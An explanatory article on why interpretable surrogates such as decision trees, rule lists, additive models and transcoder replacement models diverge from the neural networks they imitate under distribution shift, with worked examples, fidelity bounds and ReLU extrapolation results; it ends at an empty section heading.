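# Why interpretable surrogates diverge from the neural networks they imitate when the inputs change

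## What a surrogate is and how its agreement with a network is tested

An interpretable surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one, so that people can read the simple model instead. Here the complicated model is a trained neural network, called the *source network*. It computes its output from thousands or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can follow the calculation by looking at them. A doctor or a bank auditor can, however, check a decision tree with ten branches line by line. Surrogates can also imitate other opaque models. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, compared 12 ways of replacing a random forest, which is a large collection of decision trees whose predictions are pooled, with something short enough to read.

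To build and test a surrogate, researchers usually start by recording the source network's output for a set of inputs, called *queries*, which are often the network's own training data. They then fit a readable model to those outputs, ignoring the true answers, and check how well the two models agree on inputs held back from the fitting. *ReasonX* (2026) trains a network, stores the labels the network predicts for its own training rows, and fits a decision tree at most three levels deep to those labels, all in a few lines of Python.

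*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) defines fitting as choosing, among all models of a given readable kind, the one with the smallest average disagreement with the source network over inputs x drawn from a distribution p(x), the *fitting distribution*. The surrogate is therefore chosen to approximate the network well under p, with no guarantee under any other distribution. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) adds a complexity penalty to the same formula and distinguishes empirical surrogates, which need to match the original only on a finite set of instances, from exact ones, which match it everywhere in some domain. Exact surrogates exist for some models (an algorithm can compile a random forest into one equivalent tree), but most surrogates in common use are empirical.

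### The main families

A *decision tree* sends an input through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether income exceeds 40,000, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. The standard algorithm, CART, picks each test by searching for the feature and threshold that leave the most uniform outputs on either side. When the output is a number, each leaf holds the average output of the fitting rows that reached it, so the prediction is constant within a leaf. Some variants instead put a small linear model in each leaf and can use fewer tests.

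A *rule set* consists of if-then statements, such as "if the applicant has a prior default and no savings, predict high risk". Rule sets are appealing because a reader can check one rule at a time, without tracing a path from the top of a tree.

A *linear model* multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. An *additive model* replaces the weights with curves, one per feature, so that the output is h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) and so on, sometimes with a few terms for pairs of features. People interpret it by plotting the curves. *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018) fitted such models to networks trained on tabular data. In one check, a network was trained on pneumonia records in which measurements such as blood oxygen had been cut into bins. The additive surrogate was fitted on the uncut values,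 and its curves still showed the steps created by the binning. When a network combines two features in a way that a sum of single-feature curves cannot fully express, a surrogate without pairwise terms captures only the part that those curves can express.

The remaining two families concern *transformers*, the networks behind current language models. A transformer represents each token of text (a word or piece of a word) as a list of numbers and revises these lists layer by layer. *Attention* moves information between positions in the text. It scores how well each position matches the earlier ones and gives it a mix of their contents, weighted by those scores. An *MLP layer* (multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately, multiplying its list by a matrix, applying a simple nonlinear function and multiplying the result by a second matrix.

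A *simplified transformer* keeps this machinery but replaces part of it with a coarser version. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) took the numbers that determine where attention goes and compressed them to a few dimensions. In other versions, they replaced those numbers with the nearest of a small set of cluster centres, or made each position attend only to its best match. Each simplified model still runs as a transformer, so an experimenter can give it and the original the same text and compare the two.

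A *replacement model* swaps components of the network for more readable ones, usually the MLP layers for *transcoders*. A transcoder is a much wider layer, trained to reproduce the MLP layer's outputs from the same inputs while keeping nearly all of its units at zero. Each unit is a *sparse feature*, active on few inputs, which often share a theme that a person can name. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built replacement models for *Circuit Tracing* (2025) using transcoders with between 300,000 and 30 million features, of which roughly a hundred were active at any one token.

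### Measuring agreement

*Fidelity* is the degree to which a surrogate and its source network agree on inputs from a stated distribution. For labels, the simplest measure is the share of inputs to which both give the same label. In 1995, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* used this measure for Trepan, an early program for turning networks into trees, and reported fidelity between 85.7% and 95.9% on four data sets. Ameisen and colleagues use a similar measure for text. Their largest replacement model of an 18-layer transformer had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The sample included only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the figure would presumably be higher if easier tokens were included.

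When the outputs are numbers, one measure is the mean squared difference between the two models' outputs. Its drawback is that it comes in the squared units of the output, so a value of 4 may be tiny or enormous. R-squared corrects for this:

R² = 1 − (mean squared difference) / (variance of the source network's output)

An R² of 1 means exact agreement, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than a constant set to the network's average output. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) uses R² to score linear surrogates. When the inputs change, R² can change even if the typical error stays the same, because its denominator, the variance of the network's output, also changes. If the mean squared difference is 4 in two populations, but the variance is 100 in one and 8 in the other, R² is 0.96 in the first and 0.5 in the second. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of how researchers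 evaluate explanations, lists other measures, including F1 scores, correlations, and fidelity computed separately for each class when one class is much more common than another.

None of these measures uses the correct answers. If a source network is wrong about 12 of 100 loan applicants with known outcomes, a tree that gives the network's label for all 100 has a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 88%, since it copies the 12 mistakes. A second tree that is right about everyone has an accuracy of 100% but a fidelity of 88%, so it is a worse surrogate even though it predicts loan outcomes better. Burger (2026) makes the same distinction in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, noting that a surrogate can faithfully reproduce its target's errors, so fidelity and accuracy need separate tests.

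On the heart-disease records that Craven and Shavlik used, the network was right 84.5% of the time, the tree extracted from it was right 81.8% of the time, and the two agreed on 94.1% of cases. If the task has two classes, these figures imply that both were wrong on about 13.9% of cases, or roughly three quarters of the tree's mistakes. Eshbaugh's linear surrogate of a network that predicts medical insurance costs had a fidelity of 0.92 in R². Against the actual costs, the surrogate's R² was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for an ordinary linear model fitted directly to the costs. The ordinary model was therefore the better of the two linear models for predicting costs, while the surrogate's 0.92 measures how closely a linear formula can follow this particular network.

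High fidelity also doesn't show that the two models work in the same way. Mairhöfer and colleagues found that the methods that best matched a forest's predictions did not always best match its choice of variables. This would be harmless if people used a surrogate only on the kind of data that produced it, but they also use surrogates on other kinds of data.

### What people want from a surrogate

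People use a surrogate to predict what the network will do with inputs they have not tried, since its outputs on the existing data are already recorded. Lakkaraju and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a model from one hospital will work in another. They also describe a case in which experts reading an interpretable model found that it had learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia, a link that may not hold for different patients. Friedman and colleagues hope that understanding a network through a simpler version will help people anticipate failures and unsafe behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) treats such predictions as critical for safe deployment. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, go further and propose prediction on unseen inputs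 as a test of whether anyone has understood a model.

The inputs that matter to a surrogate's reader often come from a different distribution than the fitting distribution. The *evaluation distribution* is the one on which someone measures fidelity or relies on the surrogate, and a *distribution shift* is any difference between it and the fitting distribution. The *fidelity drop* is fidelity on held-out data from the fitting distribution minus fidelity on data from the shifted evaluation distribution.

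### Four kinds of shift

A lender might use a neural network to score loan applications. An analyst fits a shallow decision tree to the network's scores for 10,000 past applicants, all from one city. The lender then expands beyond that city.

A surrogate can also diverge from its network when the correlations between inputs change. In the city, people with high incomes also pay high rents, so a tree that splits on rent can reproduce the scores of a network that relies on income. In a new region with cheap housing, high earners may no longer pay high rents, and the two models may disagree even if each input value looks ordinary on its own. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) includes a starker example with images, in which every square in the training data is red and every heart is blue, while the test data mix shapes and colours freely.

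*Changed frequency of a rare group.* Suppose 1% of the city's applicants are self-employed, and after an advertising campaign 30% are. Only their share of the applicants has changed. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) calls this subpopulation shift. It hurts a surrogate because a tree with a limited number of splits gains almost nothing by using one on 1% of the rows, so it may imitate the network poorly on that group.

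Some new inputs have *values beyond the observed range*. The past applicants earned between 15,000 and 150,000 a year, and a new applicant earns 600,000. This input lies outside the *support* of the fitting distribution, the set of inputs with positive probability under that distribution. Eshbaugh built a test of this kind from Californian housing data by fitting on the middle 80% of incomes and evaluating on the lowest and highest tenths.

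Some new inputs combine familiar parts in ways that the training data doesn't. The table has many 22-year-olds and many people with two mortgages, but no 22-year-old with two mortgages. Friedman and colleagues test the equivalent with sequences of brackets. The training data includes every bracket type and nesting depth in the test sequences, but never the same order of opening and closing brackets.

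Prediction on inputs outside the observed range or the observed combinations is *extrapolation*. The four kinds of shift can overlap. If rent and income were perfectly correlated in the city, any applicant who breaks that pattern also has a new combination of the two, and a real expansion would probably bring all four shifts at once. They are still worth distinguishing because a remedy for one may not help with another. Adding more self-employed applicants to the fitting data would fix the tree's predictions for that group but not for the applicant with an income of 600,000 a year.

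### Why a random held-out split misses all four

Suppose the analyst sets aside 2,000 of the 10,000 applicants at random and fits the tree on the other 8,000. Rent and income are correlated in the held-out rows just as they are in the fitting rows, and combinations of values that never occur among the city's applicants are absent from both. Few held-out applicants have values more extreme than those in the fitting rows. For example, if no two incomes are equal, the expected number of held-out applicants who earn more than everyone in the fitting rows is 2,000/8,001, or about 0.25.

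Only about 20 of the 2,000 held-out applicants are self-employed, so they barely affect the score. A tree that disagrees with the network on all of them and agrees on everyone else still has a fidelity of 99%. Once the self-employed make up 30% of applicants, the same tree's fidelity is 70%, although neither model has changed. Burger states the general rule that overall disagreement is the sum of the disagreements in each region of the input space, each weighted by that region's share of the evaluation data. In one of Burger's experiments, the surrogates were logistic models, each fitted around a single input to explain a small network's behaviour there. The mean squared difference between the surrogates' predicted probabilities and the network's was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhoods and 0.109 close to the inputs being explained, where a reader would most want agreement.

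A test for shift therefore has to be built deliberately. Friedman and colleagues generated new bracket sequences and discarded those with a structure that had occurred in training. Li and colleagues tested 270 small transformers that had been trained to classify bracket strings as valid or invalid. Every model was at least 99% accurate on held-out strings like those in training. The researchers then tried a kind of string that the training data had left out, with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an improper order. Some models rejected these strings because the nesting was wrong, others accepted them because the counts matched, and a few went by the first symbol alone. A surrogate and its source network can likewise agree almost perfectly on the held-out set and still differ on strings like these.

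## Why agreement on one distribution leaves behaviour elsewhere open

A surrogate that matches its network on held-out data can diverge from it after a shift for two reasons. The first is *missing information*. A surrogate that follows the network everywhere and one that follows it only on the fitting data match those data equally well, so the data can't be used to tell them apart. The second is *limited capacity*. No model in the interpretable family equals the network, so every candidate is wrong on some inputs, and the fitting distribution determines which ones. New queries to the network can supply missing information, but a surrogate with too little capacity will still be wrong on some inputs however many queries are made.

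### Missing information

Lakkaraju and colleagues give a small example with two perfectly correlated features, x₁ and x₂, which in the simplest version are always equal. The network outputs 1 when x₂ is at least 0 and outputs 0 otherwise, while the surrogate applies the same test to x₁. Both models give the same label to every input in the data, so fidelity is 100%, and a larger held-out set would not change that. If the features become independent, each as likely to be negative as positive, the two models' labels also become independent and fidelity falls to 50%.

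On a graph of x₁ against x₂, all the original inputs lie on a diagonal line. Any surrogate that matches the network on this line has perfect fidelity on those inputs, whatever it does in the rest of the plane. One such surrogate tests whether x₁ + x₂ is at least 0. If the features became independent standard normal variables, it would agree with the network on 75% of inputs. Another, more contrived surrogate copies the network on the line and gives the opposite label everywhere else. Its fidelity would fall to 0% under the same change.

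In this example the correct label depends on x₁. The surrogate uses that rule, while the network relies on a proxy that happens to coincide with x₁. If the correlation broke, the network would be wrong half the time, but someone who had read only the surrogate would expect the network to keep working.

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, prove a general version of this point for ordinary prediction. A distribution determines the relation between inputs and labels only on its own support. Outside the support, that relation can take any values without contradicting the data, so an average over new inputs there is arbitrary. The situation is slightly better with surrogates. The network computes a definite output for every input, including those the fitting distribution never produces, so the data leave only the surrogate's behaviour open.

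When several surrogates fit equally well, which one is chosen depends on details of the fitting procedure. Suppose the network outputs x₂ and the surrogate is a·x₁ + b·x₂. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the fitting data, every pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits perfectly. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, explains that ordinary least squares becomes unstable when features are highly correlated, and presents ridge regression as a remedy. Ridge regression penalises the squared size of the weights, which here makes a and b both about one half. A reader would see two equally important features, although the network uses only x₂, and could not tell that the penalty had produced this result.

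Exact ties like this are rare in real data, but near-ties cause a similar problem. If x₁ and x₂ are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.99, they have opposite signs in about 4.5% of rows. The surrogate that tests x₁ therefore has a held-out fidelity of 95.5%, which many analysts would accept, but its fidelity falls to 50% if the features become independent. Whole prediction systems can behave this way too. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites work by D'Amour and colleagues in which models with equivalent held-out performance diverged on stress tests, which use deliberately altered inputs.

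### Limited capacity

Now take a source network that has a single input x and computes x², and suppose that the surrogate must be a straight line. If x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the line with the smallest mean squared difference from the network has slope

Cov(x, x²) / Var(x) = (1/12) / (1/12) = 1

and passes through the point where both variables take their means, 1/2 and 1/3. The line is therefore x − 1/6. Its mean squared difference from the network is 1/180 and the variance of the network's output is 4/45, so R² is about 0.94.

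If x is instead uniform between 1 and 2, the same calculation for the same network gives 3x − 13/6, with an R² of 0.99. At x = 2 the network outputs 4, while the line fitted between 0 and 1 gives about 1.83. Over the interval from 1 to 2, that line has an R² of −0.77, so a constant equal to the network's average output there would fit better.

This failure occurs even when the analyst knows exactly what the network computes. If the network computes x², the best line for inputs between 0 and 1 is still x − 1/6. Buja and colleagues (2014) prove in *Models as Approximations I* that the best linear fit depends on the distribution of the inputs if and only if the underlying function is nonlinear. They also point out that this dependence arises even without noise in the outputs, and a network's outputs usually have none.

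The problem is harder to notice when the inputs span a narrow range, because a curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. For x between 1 and 1.1, the best straight-line fit to x² has an R² above 0.999, but at x = 2 it gives 3.10 instead of 4. Very high fidelity on held-out data may therefore mean only that the data span a narrow range of inputs.

Eshbaugh fitted a linear surrogate to a network trained on Californian housing data, using only the middle 80% of incomes. The surrogate's fidelity, measured by R², was about 0.65 on that range and 0.29 on the lowest tenth of incomes. Eshbaugh attributes the drop to the network being highly nonlinear at low incomes, but part of it may occur because R² also falls when the network's output varies less within a group. On the highest tenth of incomes, which were also absent from the fitting data, fidelity was again about 0.65, so leaving the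 observed range doesn't always lower the score.

### What more data of the same kind can fix

Collecting more inputs from the fitting distribution solves neither problem. Ten million more rows with x₁ = x₂ would all lie on the same diagonal line. A million more values of x between 0 and 1 would bring the fitted line closer to x − 1/6, which is still wrong at x = 2.

Fitting a surrogate to more inputs reduces the gap between the surrogate that a particular sample produces and the best one for the fitting distribution. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) analyses how many inputs this takes when the source model is fully known and only the input distribution is unknown. If the surrogate family can match every possible source model as closely as desired, and both families contain countably many models, then on the order of log(1/δ)/ε inputs are enough to bring the disagreement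 rate below ε with probability 1 − δ. For a disagreement rate of 1% and a probability of 95%, that is about 300 inputs, up to a constant factor, however large the families are. If the surrogate family cannot match the source model this closely, finding its best member can take many more inputs, and for some families no finite number is enough. In every case, the guarantee covers only the distribution from which the inputs were drawn.

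A surrogate can also fit imperfectly when it has ample capacity. In *distillation*, researchers train one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) reports students whose predictions differed widely from their teachers' even when the student had the capacity to match the teacher perfectly. In one experiment with a student and teacher of the same architecture, researchers added computer-generated images to a set of small photographs. As the set grew, the student agreed with its teacher more, but its accuracy on the test photographs fell. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that agreement on test data always stayed below 100%. Held-out fidelity reveals these errors, but it can't reveal whether a model uses x₁ or x₂ when the two are always equal.

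### How far fidelity can fall when familiar inputs change in frequency

Held-out fidelity does limit the damage from a shift that only makes some familiar inputs more common and others rarer. Let p be the fitting distribution and q the evaluation distribution, and let d(x) be 1 for inputs on which the two models disagree and 0 for the rest. The disagreement rate under p is D_p = Σ p(x)·d(x), summed over all inputs. Under q it is

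D_q = Σ q(x)·d(x) = Σ [q(x)/p(x)]·p(x)·d(x) ≤ W × D_p

where W is the largest value of the *density ratio* q(x)/p(x). In other words, W is the largest factor by which the shift multiplies the frequency of any input. If no input becomes more than three times as common, a disagreement rate of 2% can rise to 6% at most. Pagnoni, Gramatovici and Liu (2018), in *PAC Learning Guarantees Under Covariate Shift*, use the same argument to bound a model's errors against the true labels.

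The middle step divides by p(x), so it works only if p gives positive probability to every input that q does. Suppose instead that a share m of the new inputs falls outside the support of p. The models might disagree on all of those inputs, and the bound becomes

D_q ≤ W × D_p + m

with W now taken over the support of p alone. Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, include a similar separate term in a bound for classifiers that vote, and consider it hardly conceivable to estimate the error in that region without extra assumptions. In the example with two identical features, m is 1 once the features become independent, because a line has no area. The bound then allows any disagreement rate up to 100%.

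Shared support doesn't guarantee a useful bound either. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are normal, with a correlation of 0.99 before the shift and independent after it. Both distributions cover the whole plane, but the shift makes points far from the diagonal more common by a factor that grows without limit as their distance from it increases, so W is infinite.

When the lender's self-employed applicants grow from 1% to 30% of the total, W is 30. Suppose that the tree still disagrees with the network on all of them, but now also on some other applicants, so that its fidelity before the shift is 98%. The self-employed then account for half of the 2% disagreement, which leaves a disagreement rate of about 1.01% among everyone else. If the mix within each group stays the same, the shift has this effect:

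| Group | Disagreement rate | Share before | Contribution before | Share after | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 100% | 1% | 1.0% | 30% | 30.0% |
| Everyone else | 1.01% | 99% | 1.0% | 70% | 0.7% |
| All applicants | | 100% | 2.0% | 100% | 30.7% |

Fidelity falls from 98% to about 69%, which is a disagreement rate of about 31%. The bound allows up to 60%. The actual rate is about half of that because half of the original disagreements were in the group that shrank.

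A random test sample of 1,000 past applicants would contain about 10 self-employed people, though the number could easily be as low as 5 or as high as 15. If the analyst looks at them separately and finds that the surrogate and the network disagree on all 10, the problem is obvious. Agreement on all 10 would be only weak evidence that the two agree across the group, since a true disagreement rate of 26% would still produce that result about 5% of the time. For a group that makes up 0.1% of applicants, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of including nobody.

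### Why access to the network makes this easier than ordinary learning

In ordinary learning under distribution shift, labels for the new inputs are often scarce. A lender that wants to check its network's default predictions in a new region must wait for loans there to be repaid or to fail. Pagnoni and colleagues use the standard formal setting for this problem, in which a learner has labelled examples from the old distribution and only unlabelled ones from the new.

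The network supplies the labels for training a surrogate, so anyone who can run the network can label any input immediately. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), which studies how attackers copy models by querying them, connects this to learning with membership queries. In this branch of learning theory, the learner chooses the inputs, and an unknown model from a known class labels them without error.

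*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much harder the problem is without such access. It considers a question-answering system that must answer at least a given share of new questions while keeping the share of wrong answers below a limit. The operator has labelled old questions and unlabelled new ones. The density ratio measures how much more likely each input is among the new questions than among the old ones. If the operator knows only a cap on this ratio, no procedure can reliably certify that the system meets both requirements across all the shifts the cap allows, at any sample size. In a test over 1,024 simulated settings, the paper's method issued certificates in 583 when it had the exact ratios and in 8 when it had to estimate them.

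A sample of the new inputs is enough to check a surrogate without the ratios. The lender can run the network and the tree on applicants from the new region and count disagreements before any loan is repaid. If the two agree on all 299 applicants in a random sample, the lender can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than 1% of applicants there.

Often there is no such sample, because people want to use the surrogate for situations that have not yet arisen. They must then choose which inputs to query. In the example with two features, a single query at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1 is enough to reveal the disagreement, since the network outputs 0 there and the surrogate outputs 1. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* gives a formal treatment of the smallest test that can decide between two candidate models. But a network with 60 yes-or-no features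 has about 10¹⁸ possible inputs, and trying them all at a million queries a second would take over 36,000 years. Query algorithms are therefore designed to pick informative inputs.

Even well-chosen queries can't overcome limited capacity. Suppose the analyst discovers the error at x = 2 and refits the line to inputs spread evenly between 0 and 2. The new best line is 2x − 2/3. Its R² over the wider range is again 0.94, and at x = 2 it gives 3.33, much closer to 4. But on the original inputs between 0 and 1, its R² is exactly 0, down from 0.94. Refitting has moved the error into a region where the surrogate used to be good. To be accurate in both places, the analyst would need a richer surrogate, such as two lines that meet at x = 1, and each addition makes the surrogate longer to read. The analyst can instead keep the simple family and decide which errors matter most, for instance by minimising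 the worst error over a stated set of shifts, as Lakkaraju and colleagues do with their algorithm ROPE.

### Assumptions that reach beyond the data

Without queries in a region, any conclusion about fidelity there rests on an assumption. The simplest is a *bounded density ratio*, meaning that no input becomes more than W times as common. This makes the bound above usable, but it can require very high fidelity under the fitting distribution. To guarantee a disagreement rate of at most 5% when W is 30, the rate under the fitting distribution can be at most about 0.17%. Establishing that with 95% confidence takes about 1,800 random test rows with no disagreements. The fitting data also can't confirm the assumption, because it concerns where people will use the surrogate in future.

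Smoothness can extend a conclusion about the models' agreement outside the support of p. If the network's output changes by at most L_f per unit of distance between inputs, and the surrogate's by at most L_g, then moving an input by a distance t changes the difference between their outputs by at most (L_f + L_g)·t. The average absolute difference under q is therefore at most the average under p plus (L_f + L_g)·T, where T is the smallest average distance that inputs must move to turn p into q. This is a special case of a theorem by Chen and Xia.

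For x² and the line x − 1/6, moving from the interval between 0 and 1 to the one between 1 and 2 gives T = 1. The slope of x² reaches 4 and the line's slope is 1, so the bound is about 5.06. The true average difference is 1, so the bound is correct but very loose. Computing it also requires the steepest slope in the new region, but someone who had seen only inputs between 0 and 1 would have observed slopes no greater than 2. Chen and Xia note that such limits are still difficult to work out for large networks such as transformers. An ordinary decision tree or rule set has no finite L_g, because its output jumps at each threshold.

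An analyst can infer the most about a network's behaviour elsewhere when the class of functions it computes is known. If a network with one input computes a straight line, two queries determine its output everywhere, and if it computes a quadratic, three do. The queries must also vary enough to separate the effects of different features. For a linear network with two features, any number of queries with x₁ = x₂ would reveal only the sum of the two weights. The surrogate family must also contain the function, or the analyst will have no readable model that matches the network, even after learning exactly what it computes. Knowing only that the source is a neural network of a certain size helps much less, because even moderately sized networks can compute many functions that agree on the fitting data and differ elsewhere.

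## How trees, rules and additive models extrapolate, compared with ReLU networks

Many functions can match a network on the fitting data and differ elsewhere, but each family of surrogates extrapolates in its own way. Beyond the data, a decision tree's output becomes constant, while a linear model keeps its slope. Networks also have characteristic ways of extrapolating, and these are best understood for *ReLU networks*, in which each unit computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs max(0, z).

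### Trees and rules

CART places thresholds between observed values, so a tree has none beyond the range of its fitting data, and every more extreme input lands in the same outermost leaf. If the lender's tree has its highest income threshold at 90,000, it gives an applicant who earns 600,000 the same score as an otherwise identical one who earns 95,000. Adding up many trees doesn't change this. *Modeling Shipping Emissions* (2026) explains that an ensemble of trees is a sum of piecewise-constant functions, so beyond the data it returns the value it learned at the edge.

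Take a source network that computes 2x, and let x be uniformly distributed between 0 and 10 in the fitting data. A tree with ten leaves, each one unit wide, outputs 1 in the first leaf, 3 in the second and 19 in the last. Within each leaf, the difference between the two models is spread evenly between −1 and 1, so its mean square is 1/3. The variance of the network's output is 100/3, which gives

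R² = 1 − (1/3) / (100/3) = 0.99

At x = 20 the network outputs 40 and the tree outputs 19. At x = 100 the network outputs 200 and the tree still outputs 19, and the error grows without limit as x increases. For inputs spread evenly between 10 and 20, the tree's R² is −3.63. Using 100 leaves raises R² within the training range to 0.9999, but the last leaf outputs 19.9, so the error at x = 20 only falls from 21 to 20.1.

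A tree's output can also become flat before the data end. If every leaf must hold at least 50 of the lender's 10,000 past applicants, at least 50 applicants above the highest income split get the same output, however much their incomes differ. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes more generally that estimation becomes difficult wherever data are scarce, even inside the support.

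Some trees avoid the flat ends by fitting a linear model in each leaf. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023) compared four algorithms that build such surrogates in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*. Such a tree would match 2x everywhere without splitting. In general, though, it extends the slope of its outermost leaf, which it learned from that leaf's rows alone. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) describes such linear extrapolation as overconfident and instead puts a Gaussian process in each leaf, which attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. Far from the leaf's data, the prediction returns to a preset function and the uncertainty rises to a preset level. The reader can then tell that the leaf has no data there, though the tree isn't necessarily closer to a network.

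How much the flat ends of a tree model's predictions matter depends on how far the new inputs are from the training data. In *Modeling Shipping Emissions*, tree-based models did noticeably worse than linear ones outside the support of the training data. The paper's flexible models, which included tree-based ones, had a flat response. Extrapolation probably contributed to this, but its effect over the range studied was too small to be the only factor.

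A *rule list* applies the first rule that fits the input, or a default if none does. Its behaviour beyond the data depends on how the rules are worded. The rule "If income is over 90,000, predict low risk" still applies at 600,000, but if the rule covers only incomes between 90,000 and 150,000, the applicant gets the default unless another rule fits, and the default may be quite different. If ten two-sided rules imitate 2x between 0 and 10, and the default is the average output of 10, the surrogate's output drops from 19 to 10 as x passes 10, while the network's output keeps rising.

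### Additive and linear models

An additive model extrapolates each of its curves separately. One common type, the *explainable boosting machine*, builds each curve and pairwise term from shallow decision trees (*Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, 2026). The results are step functions, and *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025) compares each one to a lookup table. An input beyond the last entry gets that entry's value, so the curve goes flat, as a tree's output does.

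Other additive models use *splines*, smooth curves made of polynomial pieces that join at points called knots. Depending on its end condition, a spline may stay constant past its last knot, continue as a straight line or continue its last polynomial. Continuing the polynomial is the riskiest option. If a quadratic end piece matches the network's value and slope at x = 10, but its second derivative is wrong by 0.1, the error is 5 at x = 20 and 405 at x = 100.

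*Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these behaviours in one model. The model moves any out-of-range value to the edge of the range before computing its splines, so they stay constant beyond that edge. Its other terms, which are proportional to each raw feature and to the product of each pair of features, keep growing. If two features increase together, their product grows with the square of the distance, faster than any ReLU network can.

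A linear surrogate continues its slope in every direction. It matches 2x perfectly, but a network can also bend just after the data end. Consider a second network that computes 2x up to x = 12 and then stays at 24. It needs only two ReLU units, since for positive x its output is 2·max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 12). On the fitting data, it is identical to the first network, so a fitting algorithm would produce the same surrogates for both. At x = 20 their errors are:

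| Surrogate | Output | Error if the network outputs 40 | Error if the network outputs 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree or binned additive model with ten steps | 19 | 21 | 5 |
| Rule list with two-sided rules and a default of 10 | 10 | 30 | 14 |
| Spline that stays constant past the data | 20 | 20 | 4 |
| Linear model, or spline with straight ends | 40 | 0 | 16 |

### Why a ReLU network ends in a straight line

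A ReLU unit is either on and outputs z unchanged, or off and outputs 0. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so its output is a linear function of its inputs plus a constant. A network with N hidden units has at most 2ᴺ such patterns, so it consists of finitely many linear pieces. An algorithm can therefore rewrite a ReLU network exactly as a tree with a linear formula in each leaf, though the tree is usually very large.

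Each piece is also convex, which means that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A unit in the first layer switches on where a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds some number, so the boundary between on and off is flat. For a given pattern of on and off units in the first layer, the z values in the second layer are also linear in the inputs, so those units switch at flat boundaries too. The same holds for every later layer, given the patterns in the layers before it. The region for one complete pattern is therefore an intersection of half-spaces, which is always convex.

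A straight path from any starting point can't leave a convex region and re-enter it. A ReLU network has only finitely many linear regions, all convex, so the path eventually stays in one of them. From then on, the output at distance t is a + b·t for some constants a and b. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves this for rays from the origin.

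Along a straight path, a ReLU network's output eventually becomes a + b·t, where t is the distance travelled. A tree also divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, so the same path ends in one leaf, where the tree's output is a constant c. The difference between the two models is then a − c + b·t, which grows without limit unless b is 0. A linear surrogate can match the slope b in one direction, but its slope in the opposite direction must then be −b, while a ReLU network can rise in both. An additive model with straight ends can have a different slope at each end of each feature, but it can still diverge from the network. For example, the network max(0, x₁ + x₂) stays at 0 if, starting from the origin, x₁ increases and x₂ decreases at the same rate, while an additive model that matches it along each axis rises.

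The convexity argument doesn't establish how far away the last bend is. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that this distance matters little in practice, because trained networks become almost linear a short distance beyond the training data. They trained ReLU networks on various nonlinear functions and fitted straight lines to the outputs along directions from the origin, outside the training range. The R² was always above 0.99. For networks with one hidden layer, in an idealised setting with infinitely many units and infinitely small training steps, they also proved that the slope at distance t along a ray differs from its final value by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

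The final slope depends on the direction and the training data, and it isn't always the correct one for the task. In the same idealised setting, Xu and colleagues prove that a network trained on a linear task learns it everywhere if the training data extend in every direction from the origin. When they confined some features to positive or negative values, or held one feature constant, errors outside the data were much larger. A linear surrogate could have high held-out fidelity in all these cases, because the network is close to the linear function wherever there are training data. In the restricted cases, the surrogate would keep following that function outside the data, but the network would not.

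### Rising confidence

A classifier usually computes a score s for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with *softmax*, which gives class k the probability e^(sₖ) divided by the sum of e^s over all classes. In a ReLU network, each score becomes linear far enough along any ray. If one class's score has the largest slope, its lead over the others grows without limit and its probability approaches 1. For example, with two classes and a lead of 0.5t at position t along the ray, the probability is 73% at t = 2 and 99.3% at t = 10. Hein and colleagues prove that the network's confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction, provided that no two classes have the same slopes within a region.

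A tree's predicted probability stays fixed within a leaf, because it is usually the share of each class among the fitting rows in that leaf. If 80% of the rows in the outermost leaf are high-risk applicants, the tree outputs 80% at any distance, while the network may be almost certain. The two may still agree on the label, and fidelity based on labels would then miss the difference. Far enough along any ray, both labels stop changing, barring exact ties, so the models either always agree or always disagree beyond that point.

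The theorem requires inputs that can grow indefinitely, such as income. Hein and colleagues note that it doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed maximum. The result also depends on the type of network. They prove that radial basis function networks, whose units respond less as an input moves away from stored examples, give all classes nearly equal probabilities when the input is far from the data.

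### New combinations inside the range

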